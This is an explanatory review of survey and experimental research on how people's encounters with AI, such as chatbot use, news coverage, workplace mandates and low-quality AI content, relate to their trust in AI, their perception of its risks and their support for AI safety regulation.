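# How the ways people encounter AI shape their support for AI safety regulation

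## How could the way people meet AI change the rules they want?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety regulation requires developers to test, secure, disclose or hold back systems that could cause serious harm. Governments disagree about how far it should go. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) contrast three approaches. The European Union leans towards precaution and public authority, the United States puts innovation and the market first, and China's government both drives development and keeps political control of it. The public tends to want regulation, and respondents supported it in all seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

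The source of that support is less clear. Few people have read an AI bill. Most know AI from a chatbot, a headline, an order from their manager or a fake picture. Researchers in political science, psychology and communication have begun to ask whether the way people encounter AI affects their views on regulating it.

### Four channels of encounter

A channel of encounter is a way that people meet AI. In direct use, people choose to meet it, as when a student asks a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language, to explain a chemistry problem. About a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily in February 2026 and about half did not use them at all, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

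People who never use a chatbot still hear about AI through news and other media. A retired teacher might watch a television report about scientists who fear losing control of AI, and that report may be most of what she knows about the technology.

At work, someone else often makes the choice. An insurance company tells a claims clerk to draft her letters with a chatbot, which is imposed use. A warehouse uses software to set a packer's shifts and time his breaks, which is algorithmic management. The remaining channel is AI-made content online. A man looking for a bread recipe finds a page with AI-generated pictures of loaves and instructions that cannot work. Low-quality text, images, audio or video that people produce in bulk with AI is called AI slop.

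One person can meet AI through several channels. The claims clerk uses a chatbot because she must, reads about chatbots on the train home, and may ask one to plan her holiday. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, an account of a July 2026 survey, reports that 31% of employed American adults say their job requires them to use AI. Yet a question about how often someone uses AI puts the clerk and the student in the same group. Heavy users also hear more about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about the subject, against 53% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Any difference between the two groups' views could therefore reflect how much they have heard about AI as well as how much they use it.

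People also don't always notice when AI has affected them. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and the man with the recipe may blame the cook. Neither is likely to change their mind about AI as a result, however much it has affected them.

### Trust, perceived risk and policy preference

Polls on AI tend not to separate three things that an encounter with AI might change. Trust in AI is willingness to rely on an AI system. Risk perception is how likely and serious a person thinks the harms from AI are. Policy preference is what the person wants the state to do.

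*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in AI, perceived risk and support for regulation separately in a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents said how much they trusted chatbots, robots, game-playing AI and large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. They also judged whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm them personally, other Americans or future generations. Finally, they rated measures to slow AI development and bans on certain advanced systems. People who trusted AI more tended to be less supportive of slowing it down, with a correlation of about -0.46, where -1 would be a perfect inverse match. Trust alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in support for a slowdown, so many people could trust AI tools and still want restrictions.

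People can trust AI and still want it regulated. A tenant rides the lift every day without worrying partly because the city inspects it, and she would be appalled if the inspections stopped. People's trust in AI can also come from uses that reveal little about its dangers. An accountant who relies on a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas can check them, and she trusts it because they usually work. She may still want a law that makes developers test whether their systems could help someone build a biological weapon. She learns almost nothing about that danger from using the formulas, so her experience gives her little reason to drop the demand. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers study, says that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things." Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* reports a survey in which both regular users and novices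 endorsed the proposed rules.

Trust in AI also differs from trust in the companies that make it and from trust in the government that would regulate it. A person may like her chatbot, distrust its maker and doubt that any government could keep up with either. Bullock and colleagues found a relationship that a survey with a single question about "trust" would have missed. People who trusted government more wanted more restriction, but this appeared only when the researchers held the other kinds of trust constant. Without that adjustment, trust in government was almost unrelated to support for a slowdown.

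People's answers about AI risk depend on which risk the question names. On average, the same respondents leaned slightly towards disagreeing that AI is likely to cause extinction, but leaned clearly towards agreeing that it may harm future generations. *Between AI fear and digital agency* (Barisione, Rama and Marolla, 2025) looks at another risk, that synthetic content will make it harder to tell real from fake and so add to misinformation. Policy questions vary just as much. It is easy to agree that "AI requires regulation", but supporting a ban on large data centres is a bigger commitment. Someone who says that government has done "too little" may be thinking of jobs, fake videos or the electricity bill.

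### Mechanisms and what they predict

Familiarity may make people less afraid of AI, since new and uncertain hazards frighten people more than old ones do. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed, gives West Nile virus as a new hazard that people fear and particulate air pollution as a chronic one that scientists think people fear too little. If AI follows this pattern, months of uneventful use should reduce users' fear and lead them to want lighter rules. But as the pollution example shows, fear can fade while the danger remains. According to the same list, people also fear a risk more when someone imposes it on them, as when the law requires vaccination. So a clerk who must use a chatbot may not relax as a student who chooses to use one does.

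Self-interest leads to a different forecast. Political economists often reason that technology changes how secure people feel in their jobs, and that those who feel less secure want the state to protect them. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, call this the risk-insurance framework. A clerk who thinks a chatbot will replace her should want more protection, and one who thinks it makes her more valuable should want less. But protection here mostly means benefits, retraining or limits on automation. Busemeyer et al. found that workers who fear losing their job to technology lean towards more generous unemployment benefits or a tax on robots and technology companies. That fear gives them a reason to want AI slowed down at work, but much less reason to care whether a developer has secured a dangerous model against theft.

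People may also support regulation out of concern for others. A user who finds a chatbot helpful may conclude that she will be fine but that less adaptable colleagues will not. Because of this sociotropic concern (concern for other people or society rather than oneself), using AI directly could make someone both fonder of it and more willing to see the state step in.

Self-interest and sociotropic concern can lead people to the same survey answer, so a researcher who asks only about policy cannot tell which motive was at work. In their experiment, Haslberger and colleagues set out hypotheses for each motive. Both sets predict that people who use generative AI (systems that produce text or images) will become more supportive of social policy, but they differ on whether users will fear for their own jobs. The researchers registered only the self-interest hypotheses before collecting data, so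 a result that fits the sociotropic ones is weaker evidence than if those had been registered too.

A single vivid experience with AI may change a person's view of the whole technology. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot, who deliberately installs malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind. Other participants read a version in which the assistant installs ordinary software without any harm. Those who read the bad version thought worse of chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group, depending on which they had read about. In a second experiment, the assistant had a name and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. The bad act still lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general, but not of humans. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more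 alike than they see one another.

This predicts that one bad encounter with an AI could raise demand for rules on systems that have nothing in common with it. Seeing a page of fake bread, for example, might lead someone to judge medical AI slightly more harshly. But the experiments measured moral judgements of AIs, not support for regulation, so the link between the two is an inference. They also compared bad acts with neutral ones, so they don't show whether the effects of a good experience spread in the same way.

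Personal experience with AI may also have no effect on the rules people want. People often "morselize" their experiences, as Mutz (1994) puts it in *Contextualizing Personal Experience*, treating them as separate, private matters with no bearing on public affairs. Studying opinion near the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, she found that personal experience affected people's ratings of the president more when they had seen news about unemployment. Heavy coverage also made people more likely to judge the national situation from their own. Applied to AI, her account predicts that a clerk who loses an afternoon to a chatbot's mistakes will complain about the chatbot or her manager but won't want a new law. That could change if newspapers run stories about clerks like her.

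If Mutz is right, news affects the rules people want both directly and by strengthening the effects of the other ways they encounter AI. A study might then find that personal experience has no effect in a month with little AI news but a considerable effect during a scandal.

News also influences opinion through framing, which means that the aspect of a subject a message stresses can change people's views of it. A story about a chatbot taking jobs points towards benefits for workers or limits on automation, while a story about the same chatbot and children's safety points towards age checks. If the story is about a race with China, it may well make safety rules look like a handicap. Bullock and colleagues cite work by Heinrich and Witko in which a frame about job replacement raised support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology. Because framing can shift opinion in different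 directions, the amount of AI news a person sees will be a poor guide to their views unless one also knows what the news was about.

### Effects and differences between groups

To choose between these mechanisms, researchers need to know whether an encounter with AI changed anyone's mind. Cross-sectional polls, the most common kind of evidence, cannot show this because they question one sample of people at one time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center poll is a good one, with 1,320 American adults from a probability-based panel and a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. In it, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected AI to affect the United States badly over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users, a gap of 25 percentage points.

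People who expect the worst from AI may avoid it for that reason, so those 25 points may reflect opinions that came before use rather than an effect of use. This is the problem of selection, in which existing differences between users and non-users can be mistaken for effects of use. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) uses British data to examine a related question, whether men and women differ in their use of generative AI partly because they see its risks to society differently.

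Differences in who uses AI can hide an effect of using it, as well as create the appearance of one. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, Americans under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to have used AI in the past month, and they were also more pessimistic about it. Age alone would therefore make users look more pessimistic. Statisticians can adjust for age, as Bullock and colleagues did for income, education, political outlook and other factors, but they can adjust only for what the survey measured. That usually leaves out curiosity, a trusting temperament and having a boss who likes new technology.

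Repeated cross-sections, which ask the same questions of a fresh sample each time, can't show directly whether individuals changed their answers. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* uses a British survey of this kind, so it pairs demographically similar people from the 2023 and 2024 waves, but the people in each pair are still different. A panel surveys the same people again. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose 12 percentage points between early spring and summer 2026, from 49% to 61%. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, it rose 12.5 points, which confirmed that individuals had changed their answers.

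Even in a panel, comparing a group such as "heavy users" over time can mislead, because people move in and out of it. Over those same months, the share of heavy users who expected a negative impact fell from 34% to 29%, but the share of Americans who used AI almost every day also fell, from 22% to 16%. If disappointed users cut back, the remaining heavy users would be more positive on average without any of them having changed their mind. Following each person separately solves that problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of taking up AI from the effect of other changes at the same time, such as a new job.

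A survey experiment avoids the selection problem by randomly assigning people to different experiences. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age adults in Britain three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing texts and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Random assignment makes the two groups roughly similar in curiosity, anxiety and enthusiasm for gadgets, so if their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the instruction to use ChatGPT. In such a design, an effect of five percentage points would mean that about five more people in every hundred gave a certain answer than would have without the treatment.

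The experiment tested only a single session of use, which the median participant finished in about 28 minutes, so it can't show the effect of using AI for a year. All the participants also already had ChatGPT accounts. Some may have ignored their instructions, which would usually make the measured effect smaller than the effect of use itself. AI use at work is even harder to study this way, because few employers will let a researcher randomly choose which employees must use AI for the next year.

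The causal conclusions a study can support also depend on what the researchers randomise. Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people pairs of invented regulatory proposals and randomly varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, who would regulate, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. This is a causal finding about the proposals because the researchers randomised their features. People who think AI is risky preferred safety more strongly, but the researchers did not randomly assign that belief, so this finding is open to the same doubts as any comparison between users and non-users.

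## Do people who use AI want less regulation than people who do not?

Americans who use AI heavily are somewhat less likely to want more regulation than those who don't use it, but most heavy users still want more. The best measurement comes from a June and July 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Of the adult citizens surveyed, 68% said too little, 22% about right and 8% too much, with a margin of error of 3.48 percentage points.

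Other pollsters found support for AI regulation of between 59% and 74% in the second half of 2026, partly because they asked different questions. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October survey by a progressive polling project, in which 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. In Navigator's December 2025 survey, described in its *Views of AI and data centers*, the pro-regulation answer mentioned limiting AI's "potential negative impact on society", which makes it easy to agree with. Rutgers instead made respondents choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 59% chose strict regulation while 25% chose minimal. The highest figure is from a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), in which 74% of voters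 wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

The samples differ too. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August, using a market research company that filled quotas for age, gender, race and region. Navigator Research recruited for its earlier survey from an opt-in panel of people who had signed up to answer questions online. Even large samples of this kind can miss people who rarely go online, who are probably also the least likely to use AI. Rutgers adjusted for internet use, which helps correct for this. The Annenberg poll started from a probability-based panel and included a few telephone interviews, so it provides better evidence about non-users.

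### How answers vary with use

The Annenberg Public Policy Center grouped people by how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Non-users answered "never," light users answered "once or twice" or "a few times," and heavy users answered "many times" or "almost every day." The groups answered the regulation question as follows.

| Government regulation of AI so far (% of group) | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
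|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 71 | 70 | 63 |
| About the right amount | 15 | 21 | 29 |
| Too much | 13 | 8 | 6 |

Heavy users are eight points less likely than non-users to say "too little", but they are also about half as likely to say "too much". If heavy use turned people against regulation, the share saying "too much" should rise with use, and instead it falls. Heavy users are mainly more content with current policy. Subtracting "too much" from "too little" leaves 58 points for non-users, 62 for light users and 57 for heavy users, so the balance of opinion on which way policy should move is almost the same in all three groups.

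That contentment is hard to interpret because the question requires people to compare the rules they want with the rules they think exist. A heavy user who has read about a new state law might answer "about right", while a non-user who wants the same law but hasn't heard of it might answer "too little". Non-users had heard much less about AI, so some of the gap could come from different beliefs about what the government has already done.

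The gap may also be partly chance. The sample included only 253 non-users and 483 heavy users. The pollsters also had to weight the answers to match the population, which reduces precision. Annenberg's design effect of 1.67 means that 1,320 interviews are about as precise as 790 from a simple random sample. With that adjustment, the eight-point gap between the two groups has a margin of error of roughly nine points. In the February and March wave, 67% of non-users, 70% of light users and 60% of heavy users said "too little". The ten-point gap between light and heavy users in that wave is larger than the roughly seven points that chance would readily explain. But nearly all the respondents were the same people in both waves, so neither wave independently confirms the other. A real difference is likely, but its size is uncertain.

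In both waves, light users supported regulation about as much as non-users, or slightly more. Support was lower only among people who use AI many times a month. This pattern does not fit a gradual decline in support with familiarity, which would put light users between non-users and frequent users.

Other surveys also show small differences. In the October Navigator Research survey, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents. That comparison understates the gap with non-users, because the 66% includes frequent users. Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation. In the spring 2026 Johns Hopkins survey, both regular users and novices endorsed the proposed rules.

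*Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a July poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted by the polling firm GBAO for Third Way, a centre-left think tank. Only 3% of daily users said that AI needs no regulation, compared with 5% of occasional users and 6% of non-users. Whittaker concludes that familiarity with AI reduces fear but not the demand for regulation. The poll compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that familiarity reduces fear. Its regulation question is also a weak test because almost nobody picks "no regulation". A daily user who wants very light rules gives the same answer as a non-user who wants very strict ones. The Annenberg question leaves more room for users and non-users to disagree.

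### What would happen if everyone used AI heavily?

According to Rutgers, 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool by summer 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. If using AI makes people want less regulation, support for it might shrink as more people use AI. The Annenberg figures give a rough limit on how much that support could shrink.

In that poll, 21% of adults were non-users, 45% light users and 34% heavy users. Overall support is the average of the three groups' support, with each group counted according to its size:

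0.21 × 71% + 0.45 × 70% + 0.34 × 63% ≈ 68%

If the whole gap were an effect of use, and every American became a heavy user who thought as today's heavy users do, support would fall by only five points, to 63%. These assumptions are about as unfavourable to regulation as the data allow. If part of the gap reflects who chooses to use AI, support would fall by less. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure for heavy users could be as low as about 57%, still a comfortable majority.

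Small changes in how much people use AI have little effect on overall support for regulation. Between the two waves, the share of heavy users fell from 38% to 34% and the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. If each group's opinion had stayed at its summer level, this shift would have raised overall support by about a third of a percentage point.

The calculation assumes that new heavy users would resemble the existing ones. Someone who takes up AI reluctantly in 2028 because her employer insists may react quite differently from someone who was enthusiastic in 2024. AI may also change, and a scandal or a medical breakthrough could shift the views of users and non-users in the same direction. The calculation shows only that the current differences between users and non-users are too small for wider use to erase the majority for regulation.

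### Users differ more about AI's benefits

AI users and non-users differ much more in how they expect AI to turn out than in their views on regulation. In the Annenberg poll, the shares of non-users and heavy users who expected AI to affect the country badly over ten years differed by 25 points, three times the gap on regulation. Light users fell in between, at 40%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the gap in expectations remains after adjustment for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. When the researchers considered use together with how much people had heard about AI, only use predicted a less negative outlook.

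Whittaker's figures show a starker divide, with 57% of daily users expecting AI to be good for society and 74% of non-users expecting it to be bad. Even so, the two groups may agree about regulating it.

People who use AI don't want less regulation than non-users, probably because heavy users see more benefits in AI without dismissing its harms. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how people expected AI to affect particular areas of life as well as the country as a whole. In the spring, 72% of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. In the summer, 44% of heavy users and 14% of non-users expected it to help education. But heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect a negative effect on privacy and data security (69% and 68%) and on jobs (57% and 58%).

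Within those totals, however, the strength of concern differed. On jobs, 41% of non-users expected a "very negative" effect, compared with 26% of heavy users, who more often said "somewhat negative". Heavy users were also less worried about children's safety online, though 55% of them still expected harm there. Their worries seem milder than those of non-users, but common enough to sustain majority support for more regulation.

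The same distinction helps explain two results that look contradictory. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Since daily users made up 27% of the sample, about 51% of everyone else must have been worried, only three points more. In the Navigator Research survey, though, just 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who used AI rarely or never. Rutgers asked whether people were worried, which hopeful people can be too, while Navigator asked which feeling was stronger. Both results would follow if people who use AI more are much more hopeful but only slightly less worried. Some of the contrast may also come from how the groups were divided, since "everyone else" in the Rutgers sample includes people who use AI every week.

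People who use AI and people who don't may disagree more about rules that would stop a technology altogether. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people who used generative AI more often were more opposed to discouraging or banning AI systems that have experiences of their own, after adjustment for age, gender, religiosity and political orientation. Most respondents had probably given this unusual topic little thought. But a ban would take away something that enthusiasts want, whereas a testing requirement might only delay it. When a survey question mentions only "more regulation", respondents could have either kind of rule in mind.

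### Who becomes a heavy user?

Part of the eight-point gap may exist because people who already distrust AI avoid using it. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* surveyed 1,051 American adults in December 2025 and found that lack of trust had doubled within a year as a reason for avoiding AI, growing faster than any other reason.

Age probably also contributes to the gap between heavy users and non-users. In the Annenberg poll, Americans aged 30 to 49 were the most likely to be heavy users, at 46%, and the least likely to say the government had done too little, at 64%. Adults over 65 used AI least, and 70% of them said "too little". Party is a less likely explanation. The parties differ more on regulation than users and non-users do, but 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports adjusting for such factors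 on the question of AI's expected impact, but not on the regulation question.

Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain heavy users' contentment, at least judging by a Rutgers quiz that asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right, and the average adult got 48%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults.

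### Does the pattern hold outside the United States?

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed over 2,000 people in each of seven countries about AI regulation but did not ask whether they used AI, so the study can't show whether users and non-users differ in any of these countries. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Average agreement ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with Britain at 5.54 and the United States at 5.40.

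The survey's nearest thing to a measure of AI use is a three-question quiz. Respondents had to identify face recognition as an application of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes (convincing synthetic videos) as a feared consequence. Nearly a quarter of the sample got all three right. They agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation, by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale after adjustment for age, education, income and various attitudes. People who saw AI as a high risk scored about 0.6 of a point higher than those who saw it as a low risk.

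If knowledge were a good proxy for use, this association would suggest that using AI raises demand for regulation. But daily users scored barely better than anyone else on the Rutgers quiz, which is a reason to doubt that it is. Careless answers may also explain some of the association. About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed an attention check. Someone who clicks at random will usually fail a knowledge quiz, and is also more likely to give a middling answer on regulation than someone who supports it.

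Chinese respondents loosely resemble heavy AI users in America. They were the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity, and they also agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. So people outside the United States can evidently be optimistic about AI and still support regulating it. But Chinese respondents also rated every regulatory proposal more highly than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to differences in how people use rating scales. When respondents had to choose between proposals, a safety objective made a proposal only about one percentage point more likely to be chosen in China, too small an effect to distinguish from chance, compared with 22 points in Britain. Agreement that AI "requires regulation" may therefore be a poor measure of demand for safety rules in particular.

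*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) measures people's exposure to AI but not whether they have used it. It analyses telephone interviews conducted in Germany in June 2023 with 1,506 people aged 14 and over. The "exposure" questions covered interest in AI, how well informed people felt, and whether they had recently come across AI in the media, discussed it with friends or searched for information about it. A worried person who had never used a chatbot could therefore score high on all five.

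Cremaschi and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which answers depend on which others. Before a program searched for the arrows that best fitted the data, they ruled out arrows from people's perceptions of AI or views on regulation back to exposure. This makes the diagram easier to read, but it assumes rather than tests that perceptions and views don't affect exposure. If fear of AI makes people search for information about it, the network cannot represent that.

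### When "exposure" means approval

This problem is more serious in the University of South Carolina's AI Exposure Index, which, despite its name, measures attitudes toward AI rather than contact with it. The index averages answers on four subjects: whether it is acceptable to use AI for professional tasks, whether AI benefits society and journalism, how far people trust AI-made content and their own ability to spot it, and how little they worry about risks such as misinformation and job losses. The researchers reverse the scores for worry, so on a five-point question the most worried person gets 1 and the least worried gets 5.

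A translator who works with AI all day might fear that it will flood the internet with falsehoods, while her uncle, who has never used it, assumes that all will be well. On the questions about risk, the index would score the uncle as more "exposed" to AI than the translator. If an analyst then found that exposure goes with low perceived risk, the result would reflect how the index was built, because it counts low perceived risk as exposure.

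The University of South Carolina team also splits its sample at the median score into "AI-exposed" and "AI-sceptic" groups, with about 45% and 47% of respondents. A median split puts about half the respondents on each side whatever they think, so the similar group sizes are not evidence of the polarised public the team describes in its summary. The team reports in its appendix that scores cluster around moderate values and form a continuum.

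The index can still be useful as a measure of approval. Frequent AI use was among the strongest predictors of a high score, so using AI is associated with approving of it. The team writes that "familiarity tends to reduce critical distance", but acknowledges in its appendix that the data cannot show whether use leads to approval or the reverse. Another strong predictor, the belief that AI improves productivity, overlaps with the index's questions about AI's benefits, so its association with the score is partly circular.

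The team's other results show that the index can be a poor measure of actual contact with AI. Digital engagement strongly predicted AI use, yet people who followed digital news more closely tended to score lower on "exposure".

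## Does trying AI cause people to change their minds about regulation?

Using AI can make people less keen on government limits on AI, at least in the minutes afterwards. The best evidence is a randomised British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, in which some people did office tasks with ChatGPT and others did them without it. Whether the change lasts is much less certain.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

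In spring 2023 the survey company YouGov asked 34,211 people in Britain whether they had a ChatGPT account, and about one in six did. The researchers drew their 1,041 participants from this group because they could not build ChatGPT into the survey itself. Two-thirds of the participants were men and nearly four-fifths had a degree. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it despite having an account.

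The email that participants had to improve was harshly worded and deliberately full of spelling and grammar mistakes. The two opposing texts, each about 500 words long, were about universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone). The comprehension questions came from a practice admission test for American law schools. A careful person could do these tasks perfectly without AI. To encourage participants to make an effort, the researchers paid twice the usual rate and gave a bonus to the top 10% of each group.

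Everyone then answered the same questions about their jobs, AI and social policy. The table shows the share of each group who agreed with a statement about AI, or who thought a job loss was likely within five years. The 95% interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Statement | Told not to use ChatGPT (%) | Encouraged to use ChatGPT (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
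|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8 | 38.6 | −10.2 (−16.3 to −4.1) |
| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6 | 58.3 | −8.3 (−14.2 to −2.4) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7 | 70.5 | +8.8 (+3.1 to +14.5) |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9 | 56.4 | +7.5 (+1.4 to +13.6) |
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19.1 | 16.4 | −2.7 (−7.4 to +2.0) |
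| I will lose my job because my technology skills are not good enough | 9.2 | 9.4 | +0.2 (−3.3 to +3.7) |

In the 2024 working paper, using ChatGPT lowered support for limits on AI by about eight points, but a majority of the people who had just used it still wanted them. The interval around this estimate is wide, so the true effect could be barely noticeable or almost twice as large. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), a summary of the later journal article, reports the same pattern without giving effect sizes. People who used ChatGPT felt more positive about AI, were less likely to want the government to restrict it, and were no more afraid for their jobs.

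The question about limits only loosely measures support for safety regulation, because someone who wants the government to limit "some forms of AI" may be thinking of face recognition in shops rather than tests for dangerous models.

The experiment compares people told to use ChatGPT with a control group told not to, and that instruction might itself have made the control group a little more wary of it. In a pre-test, the researchers included a group they told nothing about AI, but they dropped it from the final survey because its members gave poorer answers and many of them used ChatGPT anyway. Without such a group, the experiment can't show how much of the eight-point difference comes from people becoming more favourable to AI after being told to use ChatGPT, and how much, if any, comes from the control group becoming less favourable.

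### Fewer limits on AI, more help for workers

People who used ChatGPT wanted the government to do less about AI but more for workers than the control group did. The clearest change was in support for the government ensuring training for everyone who wants to upgrade their skills, which averaged 4.13 on a five-point scale in the control group and 0.21 points higher among those who used ChatGPT. Support for guaranteed jobs and for a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed rose by 0.14 and 0.13 points, which is small enough to be chance. One sentence in the working paper reports higher support in the control group, but the full results and the conclusion show the reverse.

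The journal version also emphasizes training. In its abstract, Haslberger and colleagues claim stronger support only for "activating" policies, those that help people into work, though the University of St.Gallen's summary also mentions job guarantees. The abstract omits a result reported near the front of the working paper, where people who used ChatGPT placed themselves about a third of a point further left on an 11-point political scale. That question came after the ones on social policy, and the researchers suspected that people who had just endorsed left-wing policies described themselves to match.

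People who used ChatGPT did not, on average, become more afraid for their own jobs, as we would expect if that fear had driven these changes. But the results differed between men and women. Among women, 13% of the control group expected to lose out to someone with better technology skills, compared with 7% of those who used ChatGPT. Among men, the shares were 8% and 10%.

Haslberger and colleagues conclude that participants were motivated by concern for workers who might benefit less from AI. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants whom they were worried about, and self-interest could also explain the result on training. Someone who has just learned that a chatbot can improve a bad email may want a free course on using it better.

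The differences between men and women are also hard to explain with the sociotropic account. The increase in support for training came entirely from men. Men's support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points, while women's fell by about the same amount. Concern for people who lose their jobs would not obviously push men and women in opposite directions. However, only 335 participants were women, so these results need to be replicated with a larger sample.

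At the end of the survey, participants wrote what they thought mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. The researchers removed 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group that had used it for the tasks, and used a program to sort the rest into themes. People who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about job losses and government help, and slightly more about the limitations of current AI. Using it did not change how much they wrote about ethics and safety. If using ChatGPT had made people worry about other workers, we would expect them to mention job losses more often.

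The remarks about limitations suggest that support for restrictions may also have fallen because ChatGPT seemed too weak to be dangerous. Someone who has read that AI could end humanity may decide the warnings were overdone after seeing ChatGPT do poorly on a reading test. Most participants rated ChatGPT as useful, but they could still have thought it harmless. If its weaknesses reassured them, trying a more capable model could instead increase support for restrictions, and the 2023 result would be a poor guide to how trying AI affects people's views now.

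### A short conversation changed less

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment from April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and others had none. Those who did were less afraid of that chatbot, enjoyed it more and judged its abilities more critically and realistically. They were also less afraid of AI in some familiar and concrete uses, such as medicine. But they were no less afraid of more abstract or speculative uses, and no more hopeful about what AI could do for society.

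This seems hard to reconcile with the British result. The British participants differed most on the statement "AI poses a serious threat to humanity," which is very abstract.

Sample size may be part of the answer. If Schmidt and colleagues had asked their 220 participants whether they agreed with that statement, and half had talked to the chatbot, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the ten-point fall that Haslberger and colleagues measured. The real odds may have been better, because averages on a rating scale can reveal smaller effects than yes-or-no answers. Still, Schmidt and colleagues could have missed a moderate change in abstract fears.

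The experiences also differed. In Britain, people spent most of half an hour on three tasks like those many of them did at work, with money at stake, and the chatbot could visibly help. A short conversation gives people less reason to revise their opinion of AI as a whole. They learn that this chatbot is pleasant and makes mistakes, from which they can infer something about chatbots and perhaps about similar tools in a clinic, but very little about AI in government.

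Another difference is that Schmidt and colleagues measured fear and hope, while Haslberger and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements. Someone can stop agreeing that AI threatens humanity and still feel as uneasy about it as before. Schmidt and colleagues also did not study policy, so their experiment does not show whether people who fear a chatbot less want fewer rules for it.

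Both experiments tested people who were willing to try a chatbot in a study. Haslberger and colleagues argue that their estimates are conservative, because people who already have an account are past their initial amazement and should change their views less than complete beginners. That may be true of people who just haven't tried AI yet. But people who avoid it on principle could react quite differently, and might see a chatbot's first confident mistake as confirmation of what they expected.

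### Five weeks of use, and a year later

Neither experiment followed people beyond the session. The effect probably fades, or stops growing after the first few sessions, because if every session with ChatGPT lowered support for limits by another eight points, regular users would soon want no limits, and polls don't show that. Following people for longer would show whether the effect fades or just stops growing.

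*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people in the United States for five weeks in July and August 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to talk to an assigned chatbot (ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini or Pi) for at least ten minutes a day about personal matters such as stress, health or relationships. They paid for the most expensive subscription to each chatbot that offered one. The other 60 people used the internet and AI as usual.

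Attachment to AI rose by 61% in the group assigned chatbots and by 28% in the other group. One participant wrote of crying when saying goodbye to ChatGPT. But general attitudes towards AI hardly changed. On a standard questionnaire of positive and negative statements about AI, the change in the two groups' scores differed by only 1.8 percentage points, with an interval from −1.9 to +5.6, which is narrow enough to rule out a large effect. People can evidently grow fond of one chatbot without changing their opinion of AI. Schmidt and colleagues found much the same after a single conversation.

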